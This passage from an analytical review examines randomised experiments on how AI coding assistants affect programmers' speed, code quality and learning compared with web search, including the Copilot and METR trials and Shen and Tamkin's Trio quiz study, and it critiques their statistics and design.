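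### Experiments with newer assistants

GPT-3, CodeLlama and GPT-4o are far weaker than the models programmers use in late 2026, so both experiments are best read as evidence about the assistants available at the time. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used newer models to repeat the comparison of autocomplete, chat and a browser alone, but several have tested parts of it.

The closest study, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), added the missing quiz. Fifteen graduate students each added one feature to an unfamiliar web application without Copilot and another with it. With Copilot, they took 51% less time on the first sub-task. They also passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without. Their quiz scores were 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

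All participants worked without Copilot first, so some of the speed gain may have come from knowing the application better the second time. That familiarity should also have helped on the second quiz, but scores did not rise. One participant passed all 13 tests by copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the quiz.

When using Copilot, the students who understood more went back from writing code to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for those who understood less. They also spent 2.1% of their time on web pages, while the others spent none. Going back to the code may have helped them learn, but better programmers may also be more likely to check their work.

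*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison of 76 developers. It is less useful here because the researchers put people who had never or rarely used AI for programming in the group without AI, instead of assigning everyone at random.

In the study by Anderson and colleagues, everyone with a high understanding of the system completed the task and everyone with a low understanding failed, whether or not they had ChatGPT. Among those with a medium understanding, all the web-only participants failed, while two of the three with ChatGPT succeeded. Chat might therefore raise progress without raising understanding, by making up for gaps in people's knowledge, but with ten participants in total this result could be a coincidence.

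In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students use both Copilot, with autocomplete and chat, and an agent called OpenHands. When using Copilot, the students mostly generated code through chat. They solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = 0.02).

For correct solutions, participants spent an average of 25 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. The total with the agent was about 28 minutes, including the agent's working time. A programmer would save time only by doing something else while the agent worked.

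Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared an agent with a limited chatbot, both using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot could not see the user's code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so that using it would resemble adapting code from a site like Stack Overflow. Fifty-four students each used one of the two tools to build a variant of tic-tac-toe.

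Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code (d > 0.8, a large effect). About 79% of their prompts to the agent just copied the task's requirements. The experiment had no browser-only group, so it cannot show whether students would have understood their code better with web search than with the limited chatbot.

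## ChatGPT against Stack Overflow and web search

Whether a chatbot helps more than a website probably depends on the task. In *Which is a better programming assistant?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave students either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT group scored much higher on algorithm problems but lower on debugging. In *Understanding Help-Seeking Behavior of Students Using LLMs vs. Web Search*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) compared web search with two chatbots for writing database queries and found no clear difference in the quality of the result. Both studies used early versions of ChatGPT, and the debugging result probably wouldn't hold with today's models.

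### Six tasks with a few students each

Liu and colleagues recruited 44 computer science students, of whom 23 used ChatGPT and 21 used Stack Overflow. According to the published version of the paper, *ChatGPT vs. Stack Overflow* (2023), 38 of them were in their first three years of university. Each student had an hour for one of six tasks, so the study was effectively six small experiments with three to five people using each tool. The researchers gave harder tasks to more able students, then randomly divided the students on each task between the two tools.

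Participants could not use any other source of help, so the Stack Overflow group had fewer sources than people in a typical search condition. This matters most for the algorithm problems, which came mainly from practice sites where users post solutions that a Google search might well have found.

Liu and colleagues' measure of code quality is mostly whether the code worked. For the algorithm problems, students earned points for each test their program passed within one second. For the library task, they wrote a program that reads text from images, and got 10 points for installing the library and up to 90 for the share of 494 characters their program recognized. For the debugging tasks, they repaired two programs. One finds the largest rectangle in a bar chart and was scored with ten tests. The other predicts the quality of wine and was scored by which of six bugs the student fixed.

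| Task | ChatGPT average | Stack Overflow average | Each ChatGPT score | Each Stack Overflow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: longest shared string | 72.0 | 0.0 | 100, 100, 80, 80, 0 | all five 0 |
| Algorithm: longest subsequences | 15.8 | 0.0 | 50, 20, 5, 2, 2 | all four 0 |
| Algorithm: counting primes | 28.3 | 15.0 | 40, 40, 5 | 35, 5, 5 |
| Library: text from images | 56.2 | 27.4 | 80.5, 78.1, 10 | 82.3, 0, 0 |
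| Debugging: largest rectangle | 70.0 | 90.0 | 100, 90, 90, 0 | all three 90 |
| Debugging: wine quality | 61.7 | 78.3 | 80, 60, 45 | 100, 80, 55 |

Liu and colleagues call several of these differences significant but report no statistical tests. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the first two rows, where only students with ChatGPT scored any points. If ChatGPT made no difference, randomly dividing the students would put all those who scored in the ChatGPT group about once in 42 tries for the first task and once in 126 for the second.

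The library result is much less certain. A student using Stack Overflow got the highest score, but the other two in that group never got their programs to run. The result is in the same direction as GILT's advantage over search engines, but six people are too few to add much evidence for it.

The evidence that Stack Overflow is better for debugging is even weaker. On the rectangle task, the ChatGPT group had a lower average only because one student scored zero. The other three averaged 93, slightly more than the Stack Overflow group. On the wine task, the two groups' scores overlap. Even if all three Stack Overflow students had beaten all three ChatGPT students, a standard rank-based test would have given a p-value of 0.1.

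The records for the rectangle task are also hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues report that one ChatGPT student gave up and another fixed none of the bugs, yet only one of the four scored 0. Perhaps one of these two had ChatGPT write a new program instead of repairing the old one.

The experiment suggests that ChatGPT's large advantage on algorithm problems did not extend to debugging, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT made debugging worse.

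### How long the students took

Liu and colleagues used screen recordings to note when each student's program first ran, when it first passed a test and when the student submitted it. On the shared-string problem, these times averaged 22, 43 and 48 minutes with ChatGPT, and 51, 57 and 57 minutes with Stack Overflow (calculated from the individual times). The researchers entered 60 minutes as the first-run time for students whose code never ran, so these averages reflect failure as well as speed.

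On the prime-counting problem, the Stack Overflow group submitted after 48 minutes on average, compared with 59 for the ChatGPT group. One of the three Stack Overflow students had stopped after 25 minutes. Liu and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the ChatGPT group was ahead at all three points on the algorithm problems.

The study reports no significant difference in time for the library and debugging tasks. With three or four people per group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

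They also noticed that the gap between the first run and the first passed test was longer with ChatGPT, and concluded that its code needs more refinement. However, the one-hour limit would produce some of this gap anyway. The gap can be up to 54 minutes for a student whose program first runs after 6 minutes, but at most one minute for a student whose program first runs after 59.

The students' comments give the conclusion some support. Their most common complaint about ChatGPT was wrong or outdated answers, and in seven comments they mentioned having to understand its code before refining it. Even so, they rated its helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for Stack Overflow.

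### Three sources of help with SQL

Kumar and colleagues studied 39 volunteers from a university database course. Each student wrote two queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database. They had 15 minutes for each query and used a different source of help each time. For one query, everyone used a chatbot that the instructor had tuned. For the other, 21 students used web search and 18 used ChatGPT.

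Both chatbots used GPT-3.5. The tuned one also had a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's messages). This prompt described the course and the questions and told the model not to give exact answers.

| Outcome | Result | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Searches or messages sent | More than twice as many with the tuned chatbot as with either alternative | < 0.0001 |
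| Edits to the final query | Just under two on average with every source | 0.46 |
| Quality of the final query | Higher with both chatbots than with web search | 0.14 |
| Mental demand | Lower with the tuned chatbot | 0.36 |

Only the number of searches or messages differed significantly. It was higher with the tuned chatbot than with ChatGPT (p = 0.01) or web search (p < 0.0001). Kumar and colleagues state in the abstract that students found the task less mentally demanding with the tuned chatbot, but that difference was not significant.

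The study was also poorly suited to comparing ChatGPT with web search because no student used both. Like Nam and colleagues, the researchers treated each student's two results as if they came from different people. The study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

### More exchanges can mean more trouble

Kumar and colleagues treat the extra messages as a sign of engagement, which could help students learn in the long run. But a chatbot that withholds the answer makes students ask again, whether or not they are learning. The counts also aren't equivalent across tools, because one web search can lead to several pages and the researchers counted only the search.

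Other studies have linked more exchanges with AI to both failure and success. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) found that programmers sent an average of 2.8 prompts for bugs they fixed and 3.6 for bugs they didn't. Experienced programmers sent about 5 prompts on average, and the others sent 25. In *Examining Undergraduate Students’ Thinking Processes and Programming Performance*, by contrast, students with ChatGPT alternated between asking questions and refining solutions more often than students with Google, and performed significantly better.

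Someone who has a long exchange might be steadily improving a solution or going in circles. To find out which, researchers have to look at the finished work, and preferably what the person understood as well.

### Was it the model or the task?

A chatbot might help less with debugging than with algorithm problems because an algorithm problem comes with a full description that a student can paste into the chat, and many have well-known solutions. With a bug, finding out what is wrong is often most of the work. In *To Search or To Gen?* (2024), a study of how programmers choose between AI and web search, participants preferred AI for well-defined problems and generally turned to web search when their goals were unclear. Six of the eight also went back to the web when they got stuck using the AI.

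Someone repairing a program also starts with code that mostly works, so they may do well with little help. This could explain why the Stack Overflow group averaged 84 in debugging even though students generally rated the site so low. Liu and colleagues instead credit the site's answers about explicit error messages and its useful links. But they class four of the five bugs in the rectangle program as logical errors, and Stack Overflow is unlikely to have a page about a logical error in one particular program.

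ChatGPT's errors were also a problem. Kou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked its answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information.

In *Rocks Coding, Not Development*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of task in a larger experiment using GPT-3.5. They randomly assigned 109 students, all with some professional experience, to solve coding puzzles or fix two bugs in a small real project, with or without ChatGPT. Everyone could use the internet. On the puzzles, the ChatGPT group took 37 minutes on average and the others took 45 (p = 0.026). On the bugs, the averages were 34 and 36 minutes (p = 0.71). Solution quality did not differ significantly on either task.

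This result fits the pattern in the study by Liu and colleagues, though it shows no sign that ChatGPT made debugging worse. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the time saved differed between the tasks. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference, so it could be due to chance.

How people used ChatGPT probably mattered too. Of the 25 people who had it for debugging, eight tried to make it do the whole job without trying to understand the code. Most of them gave up or ended with a very poor solution. Five others, often strong programmers, read the code first and asked ChatGPT only specific questions. They often finished very quickly.

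Huang and colleagues tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o mini, on nine buggy programs. The ten people with AI tended to fix fewer bugs than the fifteen without it, and some spent a long time following one wrong suggestion after another. Neither group could search the web. The study is weak evidence about debugging in general because the programs were in Eiffel, a language that was probably rare in the model's training data, and participants had to satisfy a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification.

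The results are very different with recent models. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 16 people repair difficult queries. Each used ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and Google for three tasks, and only Google for one. Participants completed 32 of 43 attempts with ChatGPT and 5 of 16 without it. They produced a correct query in 23 of the attempts with ChatGPT and in one without it.

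Sullivan and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because each person did only one task without ChatGPT. Still, the gap is large, and the researchers rotated the tasks so that the same number of people did each one without ChatGPT. Participants also reported lower mental demand with ChatGPT (a median of 4, compared with 5.5 without it). Web sources therefore don't seem to have a lasting advantage in debugging, and the weakness of early models probably explains much of the 2023 result.

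No one seems to have directly compared how people handle the same bugs with an old model, a new model and Stack Overflow. Pooling existing experiments would not easily settle the question either. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) omits a planned analysis of whether the effect depends on the type of coding task, because the tasks did not fall into meaningful categories.

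People may get less help from recent models than the models could give because they don't ask for it. When Sullivan and colleagues gave the broken queries to GPT-5.4 without a human, it repaired them 90–100% of the time, far more often than the participants did with its help. Only about a quarter of the participants' prompts asked the model to find or fix the error. Some people seem to have withheld information so they could solve the problem themselves. One undergraduate pasted in only a fragment of the query and asked for "just a small hint".

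## Completion time in the GitHub Copilot and METR trials

Two well-known randomised trials measured how long programmers take with and without an AI assistant, and found opposite effects. In a 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, freelancers with the assistant built a small web server in less than half the time taken by those without it. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced developers took 19% longer on real work when they could use AI. In both trials, participants without AI could search the web. The people, tasks and assistants all differed, so the trials can't show which difference mattered most. METR's data suggest that knowing the code well is part of the explanation.

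### A toy web server

For the Copilot trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 professional programmers through Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The researchers gave Copilot, which then offered only autocomplete, to 45 randomly chosen programmers and left the other 50 without it. Both groups could use internet search, Stack Overflow and any other source they normally would. Few people in the group without Copilot could have used another assistant, because ChatGPT came out five months after the trial.

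Participants had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. HTTP servers send web pages to browsers, but this one only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, such as the contents of a file, or an error if the file did not exist. It did not have to handle network traffic. Participants got some starter code and twelve automatic tests, which they could see but not change. Timing began when the system created a participant's copy of the starter code and ended when they submitted a version that passed all twelve tests.

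Participants who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (p = 0.0017). The 95% confidence interval is 21% to 89%, or about 34 to 143 minutes saved. Copilot very likely saved time on this task, but the estimate of how much is imprecise.

The search group's average also depends heavily on a few people. Four participants took more than 300 minutes, and none had Copilot. Without those four, the group's average would be below 143 minutes and the saving below 50%. Peng and colleagues report that their result holds when they exclude them.

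Some of the very long times may include breaks, because the researchers measured the time between two events on GitHub, not the time people spent working. Participants earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and less for slower times, down to $20 for anything over 150 minutes. This discouraged breaks, but participants who had passed 150 minutes had no financial reason to hurry, and the search group's average time was above that.

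### People who did not finish

Thirty-five people finished in each group, which is 78% of those with Copilot and 70% of those without. This difference in completion rates could easily be due to chance. But the average times leave out the 25 people who didn't finish, which complicates the comparison.

Random assignment does not guarantee that the people who finish in each group are similar. Copilot may have helped some slower programmers finish when they would otherwise have given up. Their times would raise the Copilot average, so the trial would understate the time saved. It could also overstate the time saved if people who got stuck on bad suggestions quit, because their long times would be left out of the average.

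A rough calculation shows how large that second bias would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose the 15 people without Copilot who did not finish would have taken 161 minutes on average, the same as those who finished. For the two full groups to have the same average, the ten people with Copilot who did not finish would have had to average about 475 minutes, or almost eight hours. That is unlikely for a task the job advert described as taking around an hour, so dropout probably isn't the whole explanation, though it could have changed the size of the saving considerably.

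Five people in the Copilot group also started without the tool because they had not completed the sign-up. If this had any effect, it probably made the measured time saving smaller.

### Real issues in familiar code

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR tested whether such savings carry over to ordinary work. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average and typically had more than a decade of experience as software engineers.

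Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on, such as bugs or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly marked each issue "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". This is a within-subjects design, but each person worked on many issues instead of one task per tool. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

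When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When METR prohibited AI, developers could not use chatbots, agents or LLM-based autocomplete. They could still use search engines, even though some use AI internally.

After finishing an issue, the developer submitted the code to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it. The completion time included making any changes the reviewer asked for. Developers reported their own times, but the researchers also had screen recordings. Where both were available, the slowdown was 24% based on the reported times and 25% based on the recordings.

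To allow for the fact that some issues are harder than others, the researchers used a regression with the developer's own forecast as a measure of difficulty:

log(time) = constant + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + chance error

Here "AI" is 1 for issues with AI allowed and 0 for the others. As in the regression for GILT, the estimate is on a logarithmic scale, so allowing AI multiplies the time by e^β. The estimated β was about 0.17, which means issues took 19% longer with AI allowed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

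Comparing the average times without the adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

Unfinished work was less of a problem in the METR trial than in the Copilot trial. About 12% of the issues had not gone through review by the end, so the researchers estimated how long the final changes would take. When they assumed an extra hour for these issues in one condition and no extra time in the other, then the reverse, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Developers also left seven issues undone without AI and six with it.

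The researchers estimate that AI slowed 12 of the 16 developers, so the slowdown was not due to a few unlucky people. But the sample is small, and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero. The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools did not save these developers much time, but weaker evidence that the tools slowed them down by as much as 19%.

### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had saved them 20%, but based on their recorded times, the estimated effect was a 19% increase. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

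Developers could easily be this wrong about AI's effect on their speed because they did each issue only once and had to compare the time it took with a time they could only imagine. Some also found the work easier with AI, which is natural to mistake for working faster. When AI was allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one developer reported wasting at least an hour on an issue with AI before discarding the changes and starting again by hand.

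Developers were wrong about the average effect of AI, but they could tell fairly well which issues would take longest and even where AI would help most. There was no slowdown on the issues where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as their expected savings fell. Someone deciding when to use an assistant could reasonably trust this kind of judgement about a specific issue more than a general feeling of being faster.

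People can also underestimate how much time AI saves. In the Copilot trial, participants who used the tool guessed on average that it made them 35% more productive. That equals a 26% cut in the time for a task, less than half the measured saving. Participants without Copilot gave the same average answer after watching a one-minute demonstration, which suggests that the others learned little about how much time the tool saved by using it for an hour or so.

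After METR's trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues suggest that some of them may have accepted slower work because it was easier. A wrong impression of speed might not matter much to someone who values AI for other reasons, but a company that asks its staff how much time AI saves could get an answer that is off by tens of percentage points, or even in the wrong direction.

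### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and much the same design. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results on 24 February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

In the new trial, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the estimated change in completion time when AI was allowed, so a negative number means developers were faster with AI.

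| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| New trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically significant, but there is stronger evidence of a change since the first trial. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 if we treat the trials as independent. Something probably did change for the returning developers, although the comparison is between ten people and the original sixteen, on different tasks. The gap between the returning and the new developers is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

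The main problem was that more developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. One compared working by hand again to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. As a result, the trial was missing many of the developers who expected the most from AI.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

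Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 10% less time and three take 70% less, so the average saving is 28%. If she leaves those three out, the trial will show a saving of only 10%, however carefully the researchers randomise the rest.

Random assignment can't correct for this selection because it happens before assignment. In the first trial, METR had considered that heavy AI users might not take part, but nobody raised this during recruitment. One developer said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study, for this reason.

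Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less pay by refusing. The researchers judge from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

They also found several smaller problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, only the shorter times remain in the search condition, and AI looks less useful than it is. Others said that AI changed the kind of task they took on or the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote.

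Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several at once. If an agent works for 40 minutes and the developer spends 10 of those on instructions and checks, the task took 10 minutes if we count only the developer's work, or 40 if we count the whole run. Chen and colleagues could report both figures because they observed a small number of students closely, but METR's developers had to work out their own task times.

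METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, since most of the selection makes the estimates too low, but we can't tell from the data how much larger the saving is.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post from outside METR, uses METR's published data to estimate that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted a substantial time saving. Developers probably expected savings at least as large on the tasks they withheld from the experiment. The highest estimate for an individual developer was a 25% speedup, but this is likely to be too high because it is the largest of 57 uncertain estimates.

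### Measuring speed after the update

METR listed several other ways to measure the effect of AI, each with a weakness. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but would cover less of their normal work. Randomly assigning AI access by developer instead of by task would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and differences between developers would make the estimate less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed task, as in the Copilot trial, would prevent developers from selecting tasks, but would lose the realism that METR's design was meant to provide.

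The remaining options are questionnaires, records of how people use AI in their projects, and tests of what agents can do alone. None of these directly compares people working with and without AI.

In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected that figure to reach 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. Value differs from speed, since people can use AI to do things they would not otherwise have attempted. But the answers depend on the same kind of imagined comparison that misled the developers in the 2025 trial.

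METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that followed in November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an AI model). The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

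Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, which avoids the reluctance to do so that spoiled the previous trial. Counting only active human time also avoids the question of how to treat the hours when an agent runs by itself. But because the pilot had no search condition, it can show only that the newer model helped more than the older one. METR does not seem to have published a newer randomised comparison of working with and without AI.

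### Why the two trials disagree

The difference between the results of the Copilot trial and METR's first trial is too large to be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time in the Copilot trial and from 2% to 39% more in METR's, so the two don't overlap. But the trials also differed in almost every other way.

| | Copilot trial (2022) | METR's first trial (2025) |
|---|---|---|
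| Participants | 95 freelancers, of whom 70 finished | 16 open-source developers |
| Programming experience | 6 years on average | Typically over 10 years |
| Task | One toy web server | 246 issues from real projects |
| Knowledge of the code | New starter code | 5 years on the project on average |
| AI assistant | Copilot autocomplete | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Allowed without AI | Web search and any other usual source | Search engines, but no generative AI |
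| When the task ended | Twelve automatic tests passed | Developer finished any changes after review |
| Pay | $20 to $160, more for faster work | $150 an hour |
| Change in time with AI | −56% | +19% |

The quality of the AI is the easiest explanation to reject, because METR's developers had much stronger models than the one behind Copilot in 2022 and should have saved more time. Better models probably helped later, when the estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown towards a saving.

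The form of the assistant is unlikely to account for such a large difference between the trials, because Weber and colleagues found similar gains with autocomplete and chat. It might still matter, since Copilot offered short suggestions, while Cursor's users often wrote prompts and waited for longer pieces of code. Neither trial tested this, because neither randomly assigned participants to one kind of assistant or the other.

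Lack of practice is not a convincing explanation either. Participants in the Copilot trial had only a one-minute video to learn from, and they still finished sooner. In METR's trial, developers with up to 50 hours of Cursor experience showed no clear improvement as they used it more. Only one developer was initially recorded as having more than 50 hours, and that developer was faster with AI. A second developer later told the researchers they had misreported their own experience, which was over 100 hours. Including this person changes the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

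There is better evidence that familiarity with the code matters. For about half of the issues, METR's developers rated beforehand how much experience they had with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on the types of task they knew well, and more on issues where they expected to need little outside information. One maintainer of a specialised part of a project said that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me" in that part. Another developer, using Git hooks for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

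A plausible explanation is that AI saves more time when it replaces more searching. A freelancer who has never written an HTTP server has a lot to look up. Someone who already knows what to write has little to search for, so writing prompts and checking the output adds time.

This evidence is only suggestive. METR did not randomly assign familiarity, and the issues that developers knew well may have differed in other ways. Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible explanations with data from only 16 developers, and warn against relying on any one of these comparisons. Assistants do not always save time on unfamiliar material, either. GILT had no clear effect on completion time, and neither did the assistant in a later experiment with Trio, a Python library that participants had to learn.

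General programming experience is different from familiarity with a particular project. In the Copilot trial, the time saved fell by about 8 minutes with each extra year of experience. Peng and colleagues conclude that less experienced programmers benefit more, but the estimate is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). METR's trial can't test this, because nearly all its developers had long experience and knew their projects well.

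Neither trial compared toy tasks with real ones, so neither can show how much the kind of task affected its result. Writing an HTTP server is a common exercise, and Copilot's model was probably trained on many similar programs. A bug in a project with a million lines of code may depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. One developer in the METR trial described a line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions, a requirement the AI had no way to detect.

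The two trials also had different standards for finished work. In the Copilot trial, the code only had to pass twelve visible tests, and the researchers did not examine its quality. In the METR trial, developers had to be satisfied with the code themselves and usually had to satisfy a reviewer, and 75% of them said they read every line the AI wrote. METR had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main function of an issue working on their own, but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. AI might have looked much better in the METR trial if timing had stopped as soon as the code worked.

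Pay could have added to the difference between the two trials. Freelancers in the Copilot trial would earn more by finishing sooner, so they had a good reason to accept a suggestion that passed the tests and move on. METR paid by the hour, so its developers lost no pay by experimenting with different prompts. Several said that being in the study sometimes led them to use AI more than was useful, but those who reported using it as they normally would were also slowed down.

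Results from other settings mostly fall between the two. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomised trial inside a company in which developers were about 21% faster with AI on a task the researchers had set. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, the Copilot result became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature, but every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect. The review reports that the largest field experiment, by Cui and colleagues at three organisations, found roughly half the Copilot effect.

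The drop is larger than that because the two figures measure different things. Cui and colleagues found that developers with AI completed 26% more work, which corresponds to about 21% less time per piece. The Copilot trial's 56% reduction in time corresponds to 126% more work. On either scale, the field result is well under half of the Copilot result. The field result may also overstate the gain, since developers can complete more pieces of work by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

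A single trial could separate some of these explanations. Each developer would work on real issues from their own project and from a similar project they had never seen, with AI allowed on a random half of the issues in each project. If AI saved time only in the new project, familiarity would be the likely reason, since the developers, tools, pay and standard of finished work would be the same. The researchers would have to choose the issues, because developers could again hold back those they would hate to do without AI.

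## Learning a new library with an AI assistant or with web search alone

The Copilot and METR trials measured how long programmers took, but not what they learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both in a randomised trial at Anthropic. Fifty-two programmers solved two problems with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot as well as web search, and half had web search alone. Those with the chatbot scored clearly lower on a quiz immediately afterwards, and they did not finish significantly sooner.

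Shen and Tamkin preregistered the trial, meaning they recorded their plan, including how they would mark the quiz, before it began. This makes the main result more trustworthy, because they could not pick the most striking analysis afterwards. Much of their evidence about why the scores fell comes from exploratory analyses, which don't have this protection.

### A library for doing several things at once

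Trio is for programs that do several things at once, such as downloading many web pages. Its central idea is the nursery. A function opens a nursery and starts other functions, called child tasks, inside it. The child tasks run side by side, and the parent function cannot move on until they have all finished. In an example from Trio's *Tutorial*, two child tasks each wait for one second, and the program takes one second instead of two. If a child task fails, the error passes up to the parent, so it can't go unnoticed.

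The child tasks take turns, and Trio can switch between them only where the programmer has written "await". Forgetting this word is very common and easy to miss. Python prints a warning, but the program continues without running the function. One program in the tutorial is supposed to sleep for six seconds, but because of a missing "await", it prints that it woke up after 0.00 seconds.

Shen and Tamkin chose Trio partly because even someone fluent in Python can find these concepts new. Trio is also less widely known than asyncio, another Python library for the same purpose, so fewer people would have used it already.

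### Two tasks and a quiz

In the first task, participants wrote a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. In the second, they wrote a function that retrieves records, handles missing ones and collects the results. Both tasks came with starter code and a short explanation of the Trio concepts involved, much like a tutorial for a new employee. Participants had at most 35 minutes for the two tasks together and were told to work as fast as they could.

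The AI group had a chat panel running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant had access to the participant's code and could write a complete, correct solution to either task if asked. The instructions encouraged this group to use it.

Shen and Tamkin recruited the participants through a crowd-work platform and paid each $150. All had used Python at least once a week for more than a year and had tried AI coding assistants. Anthropic's post about the trial describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

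The two groups of 26 were similar at the start. In a warm-up exercise without AI, the AI group took 6.5 minutes and the search group 8, so the AI group was not slower to begin with. The search group knew slightly more about asynchronous programming, the general technique behind Trio. Six people in that group answered all five screening questions about it correctly, compared with three in the AI group. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the quiz result, but Shen and Tamkin report no adjustment for the screening score, so this difference in prior knowledge might explain a little of the gap in quiz scores.

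*Opinionated Read*, a critical blog post, points out that the counts in the paper's participant table don't add up to 26 per group. The table's percentages do fit groups of 26, so the mismatched counts look like typos.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. It tested conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. One sample question is what happens to a parent task when a child task fails with an unhandled error. Someone who understands nurseries will know that the parent receives the error. Another sample question is when each task in a given piece of code starts and finishes.

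Shen and Tamkin left questions that required writing code out of the quiz so that syntax errors would not affect the scores. Participants could not use AI during the quiz, and one complained that they could not look back at the code from the tasks.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz is a much better test than the three questions per task that Nam and colleagues used. Shen and Tamkin tried out five versions of it and checked that each question was related to the overall score. In their third pilot, they saw people scrolling to other questions to work out answers from the code there, so they spread the quiz over several pages.

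### Lower scores, and the 17% figure

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5.6 points and a 95% confidence interval for the loss of roughly 1 to 7.3 points, or 4% to 27% of the quiz. The assistant very likely lowered scores, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

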